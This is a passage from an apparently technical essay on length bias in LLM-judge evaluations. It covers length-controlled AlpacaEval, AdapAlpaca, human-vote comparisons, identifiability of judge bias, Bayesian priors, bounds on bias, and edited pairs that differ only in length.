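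Even with ample variation, the regression gives the judge's true response to length only if nothing else makes answers both longer and better. But answers with more useful content are often longer. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, estimates that word count carried 33% of the treatment's effect on the quality of people's work in one task and 73% in another, and warns that unmeasured causes of both length and quality would invalidate these estimates. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that removing internal directions associated with empathy from a model lowered a GPT-4o judge's score for cognitive empathy by 0.40 points, but by only 0.13 with length held fixed. It treats length as a potential mediator and notes that the adjustment can't rule out other changes in the answers. If less empathic replies are short because the model has stopped asking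 about the person's situation, holding length fixed hides the loss the score was meant to detect.

### What length control achieved, and what followed

The adjustment made AlpacaEval harder to game with verbosity. Dubois and colleagues ran several models with their standard prompt, with an instruction to be concise, and with one to give as much detail as possible. Across these prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without length control and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Mixtral 8x7B's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7.

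Other models improved less. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's rose from 5.4 to 6.2. The average relative spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, partly because the controlled win rates of these weaker models were higher to begin with. Some spread should remain, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful. The data don't show whether the remaining range reflects this real loss or length bias that the regression missed.

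Length control also brought the leaderboard closer to human opinion. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that both lists put the models in the same order. The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, obtained by repeatedly resampling the data, so the evidence is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, moved up the leaderboard, and the June 2023 GPT-4 gained 20 places.

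These results date from early 2024 and concern a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't establish how well the same adjustment would work with a current judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by the length-controlled rate, and notes that the adjustment changes the aggregate but not any individual verdict. Arena-Hard-v2, which also uses an LLM judge, includes length as a feature in its ranking model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it to report standard and length-controlled scores side by side, so readers can at least see how much the scores depend on the adjustment.

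Medical benchmarks have taken a simpler route. HealthBench Professional, from OpenAI, adds up points from a rubric and then adjusts for length. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000),$$

where s is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, a shorter one gains, and a 4,400-character answer, about the average for KMed-31B, loses 7 points out of 100. This penalty is easy to understand and leaves no coefficient for a competitor to manipulate. But it charges the same price for a paragraph of pleasantries as for a list of drug doses.

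One team found that short answers can lose more points for missing content than the formula gives back. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on 525 of these cases, reports a mean score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000, because the shortest ones left out essential content. The team then added rules telling the system to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or danger signs. The team did not assign lengths at random, so the cases that drew short answers may also have differed in other ways.

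*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets its length penalty more carefully, by running each model under several verbosity instructions and fitting the relation between score and length across those conditions. It measures length relative to the median answer, and an answer with a safety-critical error scores zero whatever its length. Because the instructions are assigned, the estimated penalty isn't distorted by harder questions drawing longer answers. However, an instruction to say more also produces more content, so the fitted slope includes the value of that content as well as the effect of length.

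*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) comes closer to separating padding from substance. Its YapScore is the number of characters by which an answer exceeds a minimal sufficient answer to the same prompt, or zero if the answer is no longer than that. A needed warning would be part of the minimal answer, so it wouldn't count against the model. But someone has to decide what a sufficient answer contains for every prompt. The benchmark includes only prompts where a short answer is best, which makes that decision easier than it would be for most requests.

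Recent judges still tend to give longer answers better marks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. In six-turn conversations, the gain was 3 places. These are associations, and the longer answers may well have been better.

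### Matching lengths in AdapAlpaca

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) object to adjusting for length after the fact and try to explain how length affects a verdict. They divide an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, including its correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is how much information the answer contains given the question, which they measure by conditional entropy. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two.

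In the desirability test, GPT-4 was prompted to write biased, illogical, contradictory or toxic answers with about the same entropy as its ordinary ones. These all lost heavily to the ordinary answers. Repeating the ordinary answer three times also lowered the win rate despite adding many words, which fits the idea that the judge wasn't simply counting words. In the information mass test, GPT-4 was prompted to write concise and detailed answers. The concise answers had less entropy than the detailed ones and won less often against the ordinary answers, 16% of the time compared with 66%.

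The experiments support the conclusion that this judge rewarded longer answers mainly when they contained more information. They don't show that the sum is correct or that length has no influence of its own, because asking for detail changes wording, structure and completeness at once. Entropy is also a poor guide to usefulness, since an irrelevant digression adds information too. But if Hu and colleagues are right that length affects judgments by adding information, which many users want, then holding length equal would remove a real benefit along with any bias.

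The AdapAlpaca benchmark controls for length by comparing each test answer with a reference answer in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, in the ranges 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. This method avoids the assumptions of regression-based length control, because the judge assesses real pairs of similar length. The match is loose, since a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range.

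A subtler problem is that the reference answers change with the model. The shortest set of references won only 21% of the time against GPT-4's original answers, while the 600–800-word set won 71%. A terse model is therefore compared with weaker references than a wordy one, so their win rates aren't directly comparable.

Hu and colleagues applied AdapAlpaca to a real model change, a round of preference training that lengthened the TÜLU 2 models' answers. At the largest size, the average answer grew from 184 to 267 words, and the win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. At the smallest size, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement measured with the LLM judge therefore remained when answers were matched for length.

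A developer could also match lengths by keeping only the prompts on which A's and B's answers are about equally long. *reWordBench* (2025) did this with a tolerance of three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and had 100 to 250 pairs left in each setting. With that few pairs, a win rate has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. Matching also removes the prompts on which the change lengthened the answer, which are the ones that raised the concern about length bias.

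### Human votes on concise and detailed answers

Hu and colleagues also collected votes from 25 people who work on language models, so their study can test length control against people's opinions of the same answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions. The "enhanced" instruction asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The first three columns of figures use AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answers, and the last two use references of matched length.

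| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched | Judge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human figure than the length-controlled one under every instruction for GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, nine cases in all. For the concise answers, length control overstated the human win rate by 20 to 24 points. Going from concise to detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate by 51 points with people and by 50 with the judge, so length control removed much of a preference for detail that people and the judge shared.

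In the matched columns, the judge and the people agree to within about a point. This shows that they agreed about answers of similar length, and Hu and colleagues take it as evidence that AdapAlpaca is the better measure. But when a developer makes her model concise, users compare the new answers with the longer ones they had before. People chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time against the ordinary references. AdapAlpaca's figure for the same answers is 28.4%, which is accurate for a comparison with references of similar length, but users would never make that comparison.

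The effect of matching on human votes varied between models. It raised the human win rate for concise answers by 19 points for GPT-4 and by less than 2 for Llama, and slightly lowered it for Qwen. Specialists voting on other people's questions may also value detail more than ordinary users do. The study is a poor basis for a general estimate of how much length affects human votes, but it does show that the effect isn't always zero.

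### When equal length is the right comparison

Length control estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. This estimate equals θ only if the judge agrees with users at equal length and the extra length makes no difference to users, unless the two errors happen to cancel. The first condition depends on the judge's other faults. The second is an assumption about users, which some researchers state explicitly. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct reward models without human labels by estimating the average score at each length and subtracting it. They assume that, for any two lengths, the expected difference in true quality between the answers is zero. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the method subtracts that advantage as if it were bias.

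A report can avoid the assumption by giving both the raw and length-controlled win rates and supposing that the truth lies between them. This works if the judge is right at equal length and users value the extra words at least a little but no more than the judge does. In the invented example, the true rate of 48% does lie between 45% and 56%. In five of the nine comparisons by Hu and colleagues, the human win rate fell between the two figures. It fell outside them for all three sets of concise answers, which people disliked even more than the raw judge did.

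There is still a good case for length control on a public leaderboard. Anyone can add "answer with as much detail as possible" to a prompt, and a ranking that rewards this will soon reflect who has done it. Dubois and colleagues argue that people read a leaderboard as a comparison of models, not of models together with their prompts, so the ranking shouldn't change much with the prompt. On that view, the leaderboard is meant to compare models at equal length. However, length control protects only against gaming by length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

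The developer's situation is different, because she wants to evaluate the new system prompt itself. If it makes answers longer, her users will receive longer answers and be better or worse off for it. Estimating how B would do at A's length therefore leaves out part of what she changed.

The agreement with Chatbot Arena is the strongest evidence for length control. It seems to conflict with the human votes on concise and detailed answers, but both results can be right. The Arena figure concerns the ranking of 38 models, many of them trained in ways that made them wordy without making them much better. Among such models, extra length is a poor sign of quality, and discounting it improves the ranking. Hu and colleagues varied the instructions to a single model, and its longer answers contained more that people wanted. A rank correlation also ignores the size of each model's score, so a method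 can rank 38 models almost perfectly and still be wrong by several points about each of them. That error matters to a developer comparing a model with a slightly altered successor, because the true difference may be only a few points.

Dubois and colleagues could claim an improvement only because Chatbot Arena had already collected human votes, though the voters may also favor longer answers. They also used correlation with those votes to compare length control with two rival adjustments, whose correlations were 0.95 and 0.96. Without the votes, they could have shown that the adjusted win rate responded less to verbosity, but a score that ignored content would pass that test too. They couldn't have learned from any number of the judge's verdicts how much of its response to length people share.

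## Why more judged examples do not remove the bias

Collecting more verdicts makes a judge's 56% win rate more precise, but the length bias stays the same size however many prompts a developer adds. She also can't estimate the bias from the larger sample and subtract it, because the same verdicts could result from a bias of 8 points or from no bias at all.

### The part of the error that shrinks

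Let $\hat p$ be the judged win rate in a sample of n prompts. It misses θ by the sum of a sampling error, $\hat p - p$, and the judge's systematic error, $p - \theta$. Squaring this sum and averaging over many repetitions of the evaluation gives the mean squared error:

$$E\left[(\hat p-\theta)^2\right] = (p-\theta)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

If prompts are independent and every verdict is a plain win or loss, the expected squared error of the judged win rate is $(p-\theta)^2 + p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the judge's expected win rate, $\theta$ is the true win rate, and $n$ is the number of judged examples. The product of the bias and the sampling error drops out because sampling errors average to zero. More examples reduce the variance, $p(1-p)/n$, but not the squared bias, $(p-\theta)^2$, which doesn't depend on $n$.

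In the invented example, the squared bias is 0.08², or 0.0064, and the variance is 0.2464/n. They are equal at about 39 prompts, and almost all real evaluations use more than that. The last column of the table gives the square root of the mean squared error, which measures how far the win rate typically is from θ.

| Prompts | 95% interval around a judged win rate of 56% | Typical error as an estimate of θ |
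|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3% to 65.7% | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 52.9% to 59.1% | 8.2 points |
| 10,000 | 55.0% to 57.0% | 8.0 points |
| 100,000 | 55.7% to 56.3% | 8.0 points |

As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 56% rather than the true 48%, which can leave the developer worse off. With 100 prompts, the interval would be wide enough to include 48% in about 64% of repetitions. With 1,000 prompts, it would include 48% in about one repetition in a thousand.

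The gap between p and θ depends on how often the judge errs in each direction. Let q1 be how often it picks B when B is truly better, and q0 how often it picks A when A is truly better. Fiedler gives the relation

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

In the example, q1 is 92.7% and q0 is 77.9%, so p is 44.5% plus 11.5%, or 56%. Sample size doesn't appear in the equation. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of p, but there is still one equation with three unknowns, and measuring q1 or q0 requires knowing which answers were truly better.

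Using the same judge for both models cancels its bias only under some conditions, which Schultzberg (2026) derives in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for a pointwise judge that passes or fails each answer. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. The judged difference between the models is then the true difference multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85. A true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

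The sign of the measured effect can change if the judge treats the two models' answers differently. In Schultzberg's example, the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to pass the new system's good answers than the old system's, and 65% of the new system's answers are good. This lowers the new system's judged pass rate by 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points. The true 2-point gain appears as a 0.25-point loss.

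A preference for length usually has the opposite effect when a change lengthens answers. If the judge is 3 points less likely to fail the new system's bad answers because they are long, the new system's score rises by 0.03 × 35, or 1.05 points. That would turn a true loss of 1 point into a judged gain of 0.2. As Schultzberg says, more tasks only make the biased conclusion more precise.

### Running the judge again, or adding more judges

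An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this instability from systematic bias. At a high-randomness setting, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. Repeated runs average out the instability. If the developer ran her judge a thousand times on every pair, she would learn very accurately how likely it is to prefer each answer, but the average of those probabilities would still be p.

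Using several judges removes a little more. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues analyse this in *CyclicJudge* (2026), where K judges from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$ score m answers to each of n test scenarios. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

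The σ² terms measure variation between scenarios (α), between a model's repeated answers (β), in the leftover noise (ε) and between lenient and strict judges (γ). Adding scenarios shrinks every term except γ, which falls only when more judges from the panel are used. With one judge and one answer per MT-bench question, γ made up more than 94% of the variance. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best of five models in 51% of repetitions, and rotating through all five judges reduced this to 20%.

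But that comparison uses the panel's own average as the standard. Zhu and colleagues note that in their model, any bias common to the whole panel becomes part of the evaluated model's score. If all five judges give too much credit for length, rotating through them produces a very stable estimate that still includes that bias.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel provides less evidence than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206 and found that they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. In one example, a test that treated 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for significance. The z-score fell to 1.52 when the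 test accounted for several votes being on the same pair. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise attributes the failure of majority voting in its jury experiment to dependent votes.

### Two worlds with the same verdicts

Averaging is the simplest way to use the verdicts, and a better method might recover θ from the same data. Such a method can exist only if θ is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If two different values of θ would produce exactly the same data, no method can tell which is right.

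*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) considers raters who must choose A or B even when they see no difference. Suppose 60% choose A. It could be that 60% truly prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the other half see a tie and split 60 to 40. Both cases produce the same result, so collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish them.

The developer has the same problem with length. Suppose there are two worlds with the same models, prompts and judge. In both, users would favour B on 45% of prompts if the two answers were equally long.

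| | World 1: the extra length helps | World 2: the judge over-rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| Users favour B at equal length | 45% | 45% |
| What the extra length is worth to users | +11 points | +3 points |
| True preference rate, θ | 56% | 48% |
| What the judge adds beyond that | 0 points | +8 points |
| Judged win rate, p | 56% | 56% |

In world 1, the prompts might come from students who want every step of a solution, while in world 2 the same prompts come from engineers who mostly want the result. The judge receives a prompt and two answers, which are the same in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict on every pair. However many verdicts, answers and answer lengths the developer collects, she will have no evidence about which world she is in.

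This limits how accurate any method that uses judge data alone can be, because it must give the same estimate of θ in both worlds. The true value is 56% in world 1 and 48% in world 2, so an estimate that is right in one world is 8 points out in the other. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 52%, which is 4 points out in either world and leaves unclear whether the change helped.

The developer can't rule out either world on general grounds. The human votes on concise and detailed answers show that people sometimes value extra length, and the padding tests show that some judges reward it even when it adds nothing.

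### What pairwise comparisons can determine

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves a stronger version of this result for a standard statistical model of judging. The model covers a pool of answers to one question, and the judge compares them two at a time. In this model θ has a different meaning from the one used so far: $\theta_a$ is the quality of answer a. The number $x_a$ describes a feature that might bias the judge, such as 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. The coefficient c is the credit the judge gives for that feature beyond its contribution to quality, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

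$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa.$$

For any number δ, adding $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible pair of answers. The new qualities raise the log-odds by δ times the difference in x between the two answers, and the new coefficient lowers them by the same amount. The comparisons therefore determine only the apparent quality of each answer, $\theta + cx$, up to a constant shared by all answers. They can't determine how much of it is quality and how much is the judge's bias toward elaboration.

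Suppose the judge prefers an elaborated answer to a terse one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1. If c is the judge's bias toward elaborated answers, the elaborated answer may be better by 1 unit with c equal to 0, equally good with c equal to 1, or worse by half a unit with c equal to 1.5. Comparing these answers with others in the pool doesn't show which is true, because the judge's preferences would be the same if every elaborated answer were better or worse by the same amount and c changed to offset it.

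Counting the judge's wins therefore ranks the worse answer higher whenever its credit for elaboration is larger than the better answer's lead in quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, counting wins found on average only half of the five best answers in a pool of thirty, even after the judge had compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons.

The researchers also checked the theorem numerically on 48 pools of real verdicts from four judges, with 16 to 80 answers per pool. For each pool, they fixed c at a series of values up to 1 unit either side of their estimate, and each time chose the qualities and κ that best fitted the verdicts. They compared the fits by log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit in units called nats. A drop of about 2 nats would usually be enough to reject a value of c. The difference between values was 0.0000 nats in every pool, from the smallest,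 with 240 comparisons, to the largest, with 6,320.

The algebra guarantees these zeros, so they confirm only that the calculation matches the proof. An earlier version of the test found a large drop in fit because it changed c without refitting the qualities, which could have compensated exactly. Such a drop could easily be mistaken for proof that the data identify the bias.

The developer's own data are even less informative. She has one answer from A and one from B on each prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown difference in quality. Shifting these quality differences in proportion to the differences in length, and changing c to match, leaves the probability of every verdict the same but changes how often B is truly better.

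A developer can separate position bias from the judge's preference for an answer by showing it the same two answers in both orders. Zhang and colleagues prove that such swaps identify position bias, provided it is the judge's only bias. Suppose the judge picks A 73% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, which are log-odds of 1 and 0. Half the sum of the log-odds, 0.5, is the judge's preference for A itself, and half the difference, also 0.5, is its preference for first place. Swapping works because it changes an answer's position without changing its content. Length can't be varied this way in natural answers, because each comes at only one length. A developer can instead write the same content at two lengths, but this requires building new pairs.

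The argument rests on three premises, and there is a serious objection to each. The first is that the length of an answer can be related to its quality in any way. The second is that instructions may not remove the judge's bias, and that even a strong judge may still have some. The third is that the developer has no outside knowledge of how much of the judge's response to length reflects quality and how much is bias.

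### Length varies within a model

Length-controlled AlpacaEval seems to contradict the theorem, because it produces a definite coefficient for length by using how the lengths of both models' answers vary from prompt to prompt.

Unlike the theorem, the regression assumes that each model has one general strength instead of a separate quality for each answer. Even if that assumption held, the regression could find only that the judge gives B 11 points for extra length, which is true whether users value that length at 11 points or at 3. The developer needs to know which value is right, and the regression has no data on users.

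The same kind of regression can work well when it is fitted to human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* used the human labels in LLMBar to fit one that predicted the better answer from GPT-4o-mini's score and the differences in length and formatting. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one adversarial group of pairs and from 63% to 80% on another. On the ordinary pairs, where the longer answer was slightly more often the better one, agreement fell from 94% to 93%. Human labels make it possible to estimate how much of the length preference to remove, which can't be done from the judge's verdicts alone.

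### Telling the judge to ignore length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends instructing the judge to "penalise unnecessary length" and to focus on the quality of information. This advice is sensible and takes almost no effort to apply. But the judge can follow it correctly only if it can already distinguish necessary from unnecessary length, and that distinction depends on users.

Statistically, a judge given a new instruction is a new judge, with its own win rate and bias. Suppose the developer adds the instruction and her judged win rate falls from 56% to 51%. The instruction may have removed 5 points of bias, or it may have made the judge mark down caveats and worked steps that users wanted. Both explanations fit the two win rates, and the new 51%, like the old 56%, could come from different combinations of true effect and bias.

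Instructions can also have unintended effects. Soumik's request for step-by-step analysis made most of his judges favour longer answers more. The same could happen with an instruction against verbosity, and a developer can test for it only with pairs where she already knows how the extra words affect the answer's quality.

The guide's alternative is to cut all answers to a fixed length before judging. This makes the lengths equal, but the judge then assesses texts that no user will receive, and the cut removes any warning at the end of a long answer.

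### Using a stronger judge

If frontier judges had no length bias, the developer could pay for one and use p without correction. This is the most promising objection because measured bias tends to fall as judges improve. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added the same harmless padding to answers in LLMBar. The verbosity score fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. The paper describes these stronger judges as less biased, not unbiased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases it tested, although that model is now old and the finding isn't specific to length.

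*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports elaboration coefficients close to zero for several frontier judges, but even a small bias matters when the true effect is small. GPT-5.1's coefficient of +0.14 means that it would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers 53.5% of the time. A change that only added elaboration would show a gain of 3.5 points, which is larger than the 2-point loss in the developer's example. Claude Opus 4.8's coefficient of +0.05 would give a gain of about 1.2 points.

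By the paper's theorem, the verdicts alone can't determine these coefficients. They are meaningful because the researchers built the test answers themselves, so they knew the quality of each one and could keep the correlation between quality and elaboration below 0.12. The best evidence that frontier judges have little length bias therefore comes from test sets with known right answers. A developer who relies on that evidence is using someone else's labels and assuming that the judge behaves the same way on her users' questions. That assumption may be reasonable for factual questions, but it is weaker for advice or explanations, where users differ about how much detail they want.

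### Putting a prior on the bias

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. With a prior on quality and another on c, the model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives a single best estimate of each, which looks like a solution to the problem. The paper derives what the estimate of c amounts to. For N answers with apparent quality φ, it is

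$$\hat c = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}},$$

where λ sets how tightly the prior holds the qualities together and τ is how large a bias it allows. With the paper's usual settings (30 answers, about half of them elaborated), the $\tau^{-2}$ term lowers the estimate by only about 1%. What remains is the slope of apparent quality on elaboration. Since apparent quality is $\theta + cx$, this slope is the true c plus the slope of real quality on elaboration. If elaborated answers are better by 0.7 units on average and the judge adds 0.3 of bias, the method reports a bias of about 1.0 and subtracts all of it.

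So the correction depends on the prior's assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. It works where that is true. With Llama 3.1 8B, on pools built to make it true, the share of the five best answers found rose from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to have higher human scores, the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where longer answers tend to rank higher, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. That correlation can't be determined from the verdicts. Choosing the prior's width from the data doesn't help either, because every width fits the verdicts equally well.

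A prior that reflects what the developer believes about her judge's bias lets her state her uncertainty correctly, but more verdicts hardly reduce that uncertainty. Suppose she thinks from published tests that the judge favours B by about 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and otherwise has no opinion about θ. After 1,000 prompts and a win rate of 56%, she should estimate θ at about 52% and the chance that B is truly better at 68%. After 100,000 prompts with the same win rate, that chance rises to 69%, and unlimited data would not raise it further. If she started out thinking the two worlds equally likely, they would stay equally likely however many verdicts she collected, because each verdict is equally probable in both.

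### What a bound on the bias gives

The developer doesn't have to know the bias exactly. If the judge's win rate is within b points of θ, in either direction, then

$$p - b \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; p + b.$$

If p is 56% and b is 8 points, θ lies between 48% and 64%, so the change may have made the model worse. If p were 60% with the same b, θ would lie between 52% and 68%, and the change would be an improvement. The sign of the true effect is known only when p is more than b away from 50%.

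One way to set b is to use the judge's rate of agreement with people. The gap between p and θ can't exceed the total share of wrong verdicts, because at worst every error favours the same model. At 85% agreement, b is 15 points, and θ lies between 41% and 71%. At the 70% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for closely matched models, θ lies between 26% and 86%. These ranges are safe, but they are so wide that they are of little use for a small change.

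Direct comparisons of judges with human raters give tighter figures. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9. Two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. The average over all judges was 4.7. If the developer set b to 4.7, she would conclude that θ is above 51% and release B. With b at 11.3, θ could be as low as 44.7%.

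Her decision therefore depends on which figure fits her judge, and an average doesn't limit how large the bias can be. The bias may also change with the prompts. When annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 79.4% of the time in Spanish and 53.6% in Yoruba.

Knowing the direction of the bias helps even if the developer doesn't know its size. If her judge's errors favour B overall, θ can't be higher than p, so a judged win rate of 47% would mean a real loss for B. She does have to be right about the direction, and the negative coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that not every judge favours elaboration.

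A formal guarantee about a judge's bias may not give a value for b. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores move when its inputs are altered in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise. This guarantees that a random alteration of the same kind will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. In the paper's tests, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

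The guarantee from Feuer and colleagues covers only the alterations they measured and any others with no larger effect. It also compares the judge's decision with the one the same judge would have made without the alteration, which they note may itself be wrong. To apply the method to length, someone would first have to produce longer and shorter versions of an answer that are equally useful to users.

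More judged data still reduces the sampling error, which is added to b. With a b of 8 points, the full margin around the judged win rate is 17.7 points for 100 prompts, 11.1 for 1,000, 9.0 for 10,000 and 8.3 for 100,000. The first 900 extra prompts narrow the margin by nearly 7 points, while the next 99,000 narrow it by less than 3. After the first few thousand prompts, the developer would do better to spend her money on reducing b.

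A large sample can also show precisely how the judge's verdicts vary with length, whether it favours the first position, and on which kinds of prompt it prefers B. If two versions give answers of the same length and style, so the judge's errors affect both alike, a large sample can detect a small difference between them. If the developer later collects human labels on some of the pairs, the judge's verdicts on the remaining pairs can make the corrected estimate more precise than the labels alone would.

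## Using pairs that differ only in length

Each natural answer has only one length, so a developer who wants to isolate the effect of length has to create the comparison herself. She can have a language model rewrite the same content at another length and see how the judge's verdicts change. This measures the judge's response to added words. To estimate the true preference rate, θ, from this measurement, she has to assume that the added words make no difference to users.

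### Padding the old model's answers

In the running example, the new model B's answers are 40% longer than the old model A's, and the judge prefers B on 56% of prompts. The developer can take four steps to estimate how much of this preference comes from length.

1. A language model lengthens each of A's answers by 40%, with instructions to add no facts, advice or examples.
2. The developer reads a sample to check for added content, and counts the words to check the length.
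3. The judge compares B with the padded A, using the same prompts and judge prompt as before.
4. She subtracts the rise in A's win rate from B's original win rate.

Suppose A wins 44% of the time with its original answers and 52% with the padded ones. Padding gained A 8 points. Subtracting those from the other model's original 56% gives 48%, the true rate in the example. More prompts do help here, because they make the 8-point estimate as precise as she likes.

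That figure describes the judge, however. Let g be the number of points the judge gives for padding, and u the number of points the padding is worth to users. The judge's bias for this edit is g − u. If it over-credits B's extra words by the same amount and makes no other net error, then

$$\theta = p - (g - u).$$

The judge's verdicts determine p and g but carry no information about u. The neutral-edit assumption sets u to zero, so θ = p − g. If padding wastes users' time and u is −2 points, θ is 46% instead of 48%.

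This method isolates the judge's bias more accurately than length control, which removed all 11 points that the judge gave B for its length and gave an estimate of 45%. Padding A removes only the 8 points that the judge would give for empty words, and keeps the 3 points that B's extra content was worth.

The subtraction fails if B's extra words are useful in a way that the padding isn't. Suppose they are worked steps that students want, and θ really is 56%. The judge sees the same texts as before, so padding A still gains 8 points and the subtraction still gives 48%, which is now 8 points too low. The experiment shows that the judge rewards padding, but it doesn't test whether B's extra words are padding.

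Shortening B's answers would give the developer some evidence on that. If an editor can cut them to A's length and keep every claim, the extra words were probably padding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used this kind of edit to find out why two judges built on Google's Gemma models scored the same texts differently. Length was among the strongest correlates of the gap, so a regression on the natural texts could easily have attributed the gap to length. But when an editing model condensed the 24 texts with the largest deviations, keeping every technical claim and number, the gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.21. The editor aimed for 60% of the original length and reached a median of 69%, so even a compression meant to be lossless may miss its target length.

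Sometimes a text can't be shortened without losing content. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares ways to have language models write short descriptions of patients. One method's vignettes were longer and scored higher on how well they conveyed the patient's sense of threat, but this advantage collapsed when the vignettes were matched for length. Shortening the longer vignettes would have removed the threat content too, "since the content is the additional words".

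### Rendering the same content at two lengths

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the verdicts from ordinary comparisons aren't enough to separate an answer's quality from c, the judge's undue credit for elaboration. It solves this identification problem by using edited pairs.

In the paired rendering design, the two answers have the same content, so their qualities cancel. This leaves the judge's preference for the elaborated version, c, and its preference for whichever answer comes first, κ. The log-odds that the judge picks the elaborated version are c + κ when that version comes first and c − κ when it comes second. Suppose the elaborated version wins 80% of the time in first place and 65% in second, which are log-odds of 1.39 and 0.62. Their average, 1.0, is c, and half their difference, 0.38, is κ. If the same judge's log-odds of preferring an elaborated answer to a terse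 one with different content also averaged 1.0 over both orders, the developer could conclude that those two answers were equally good.

The same step keeps the non-identifiability proof from applying here. That proof offset changes in c by changing the quality of elaborated answers alone, but here the elaborated and terse versions have the same quality, so one can't change without the other.

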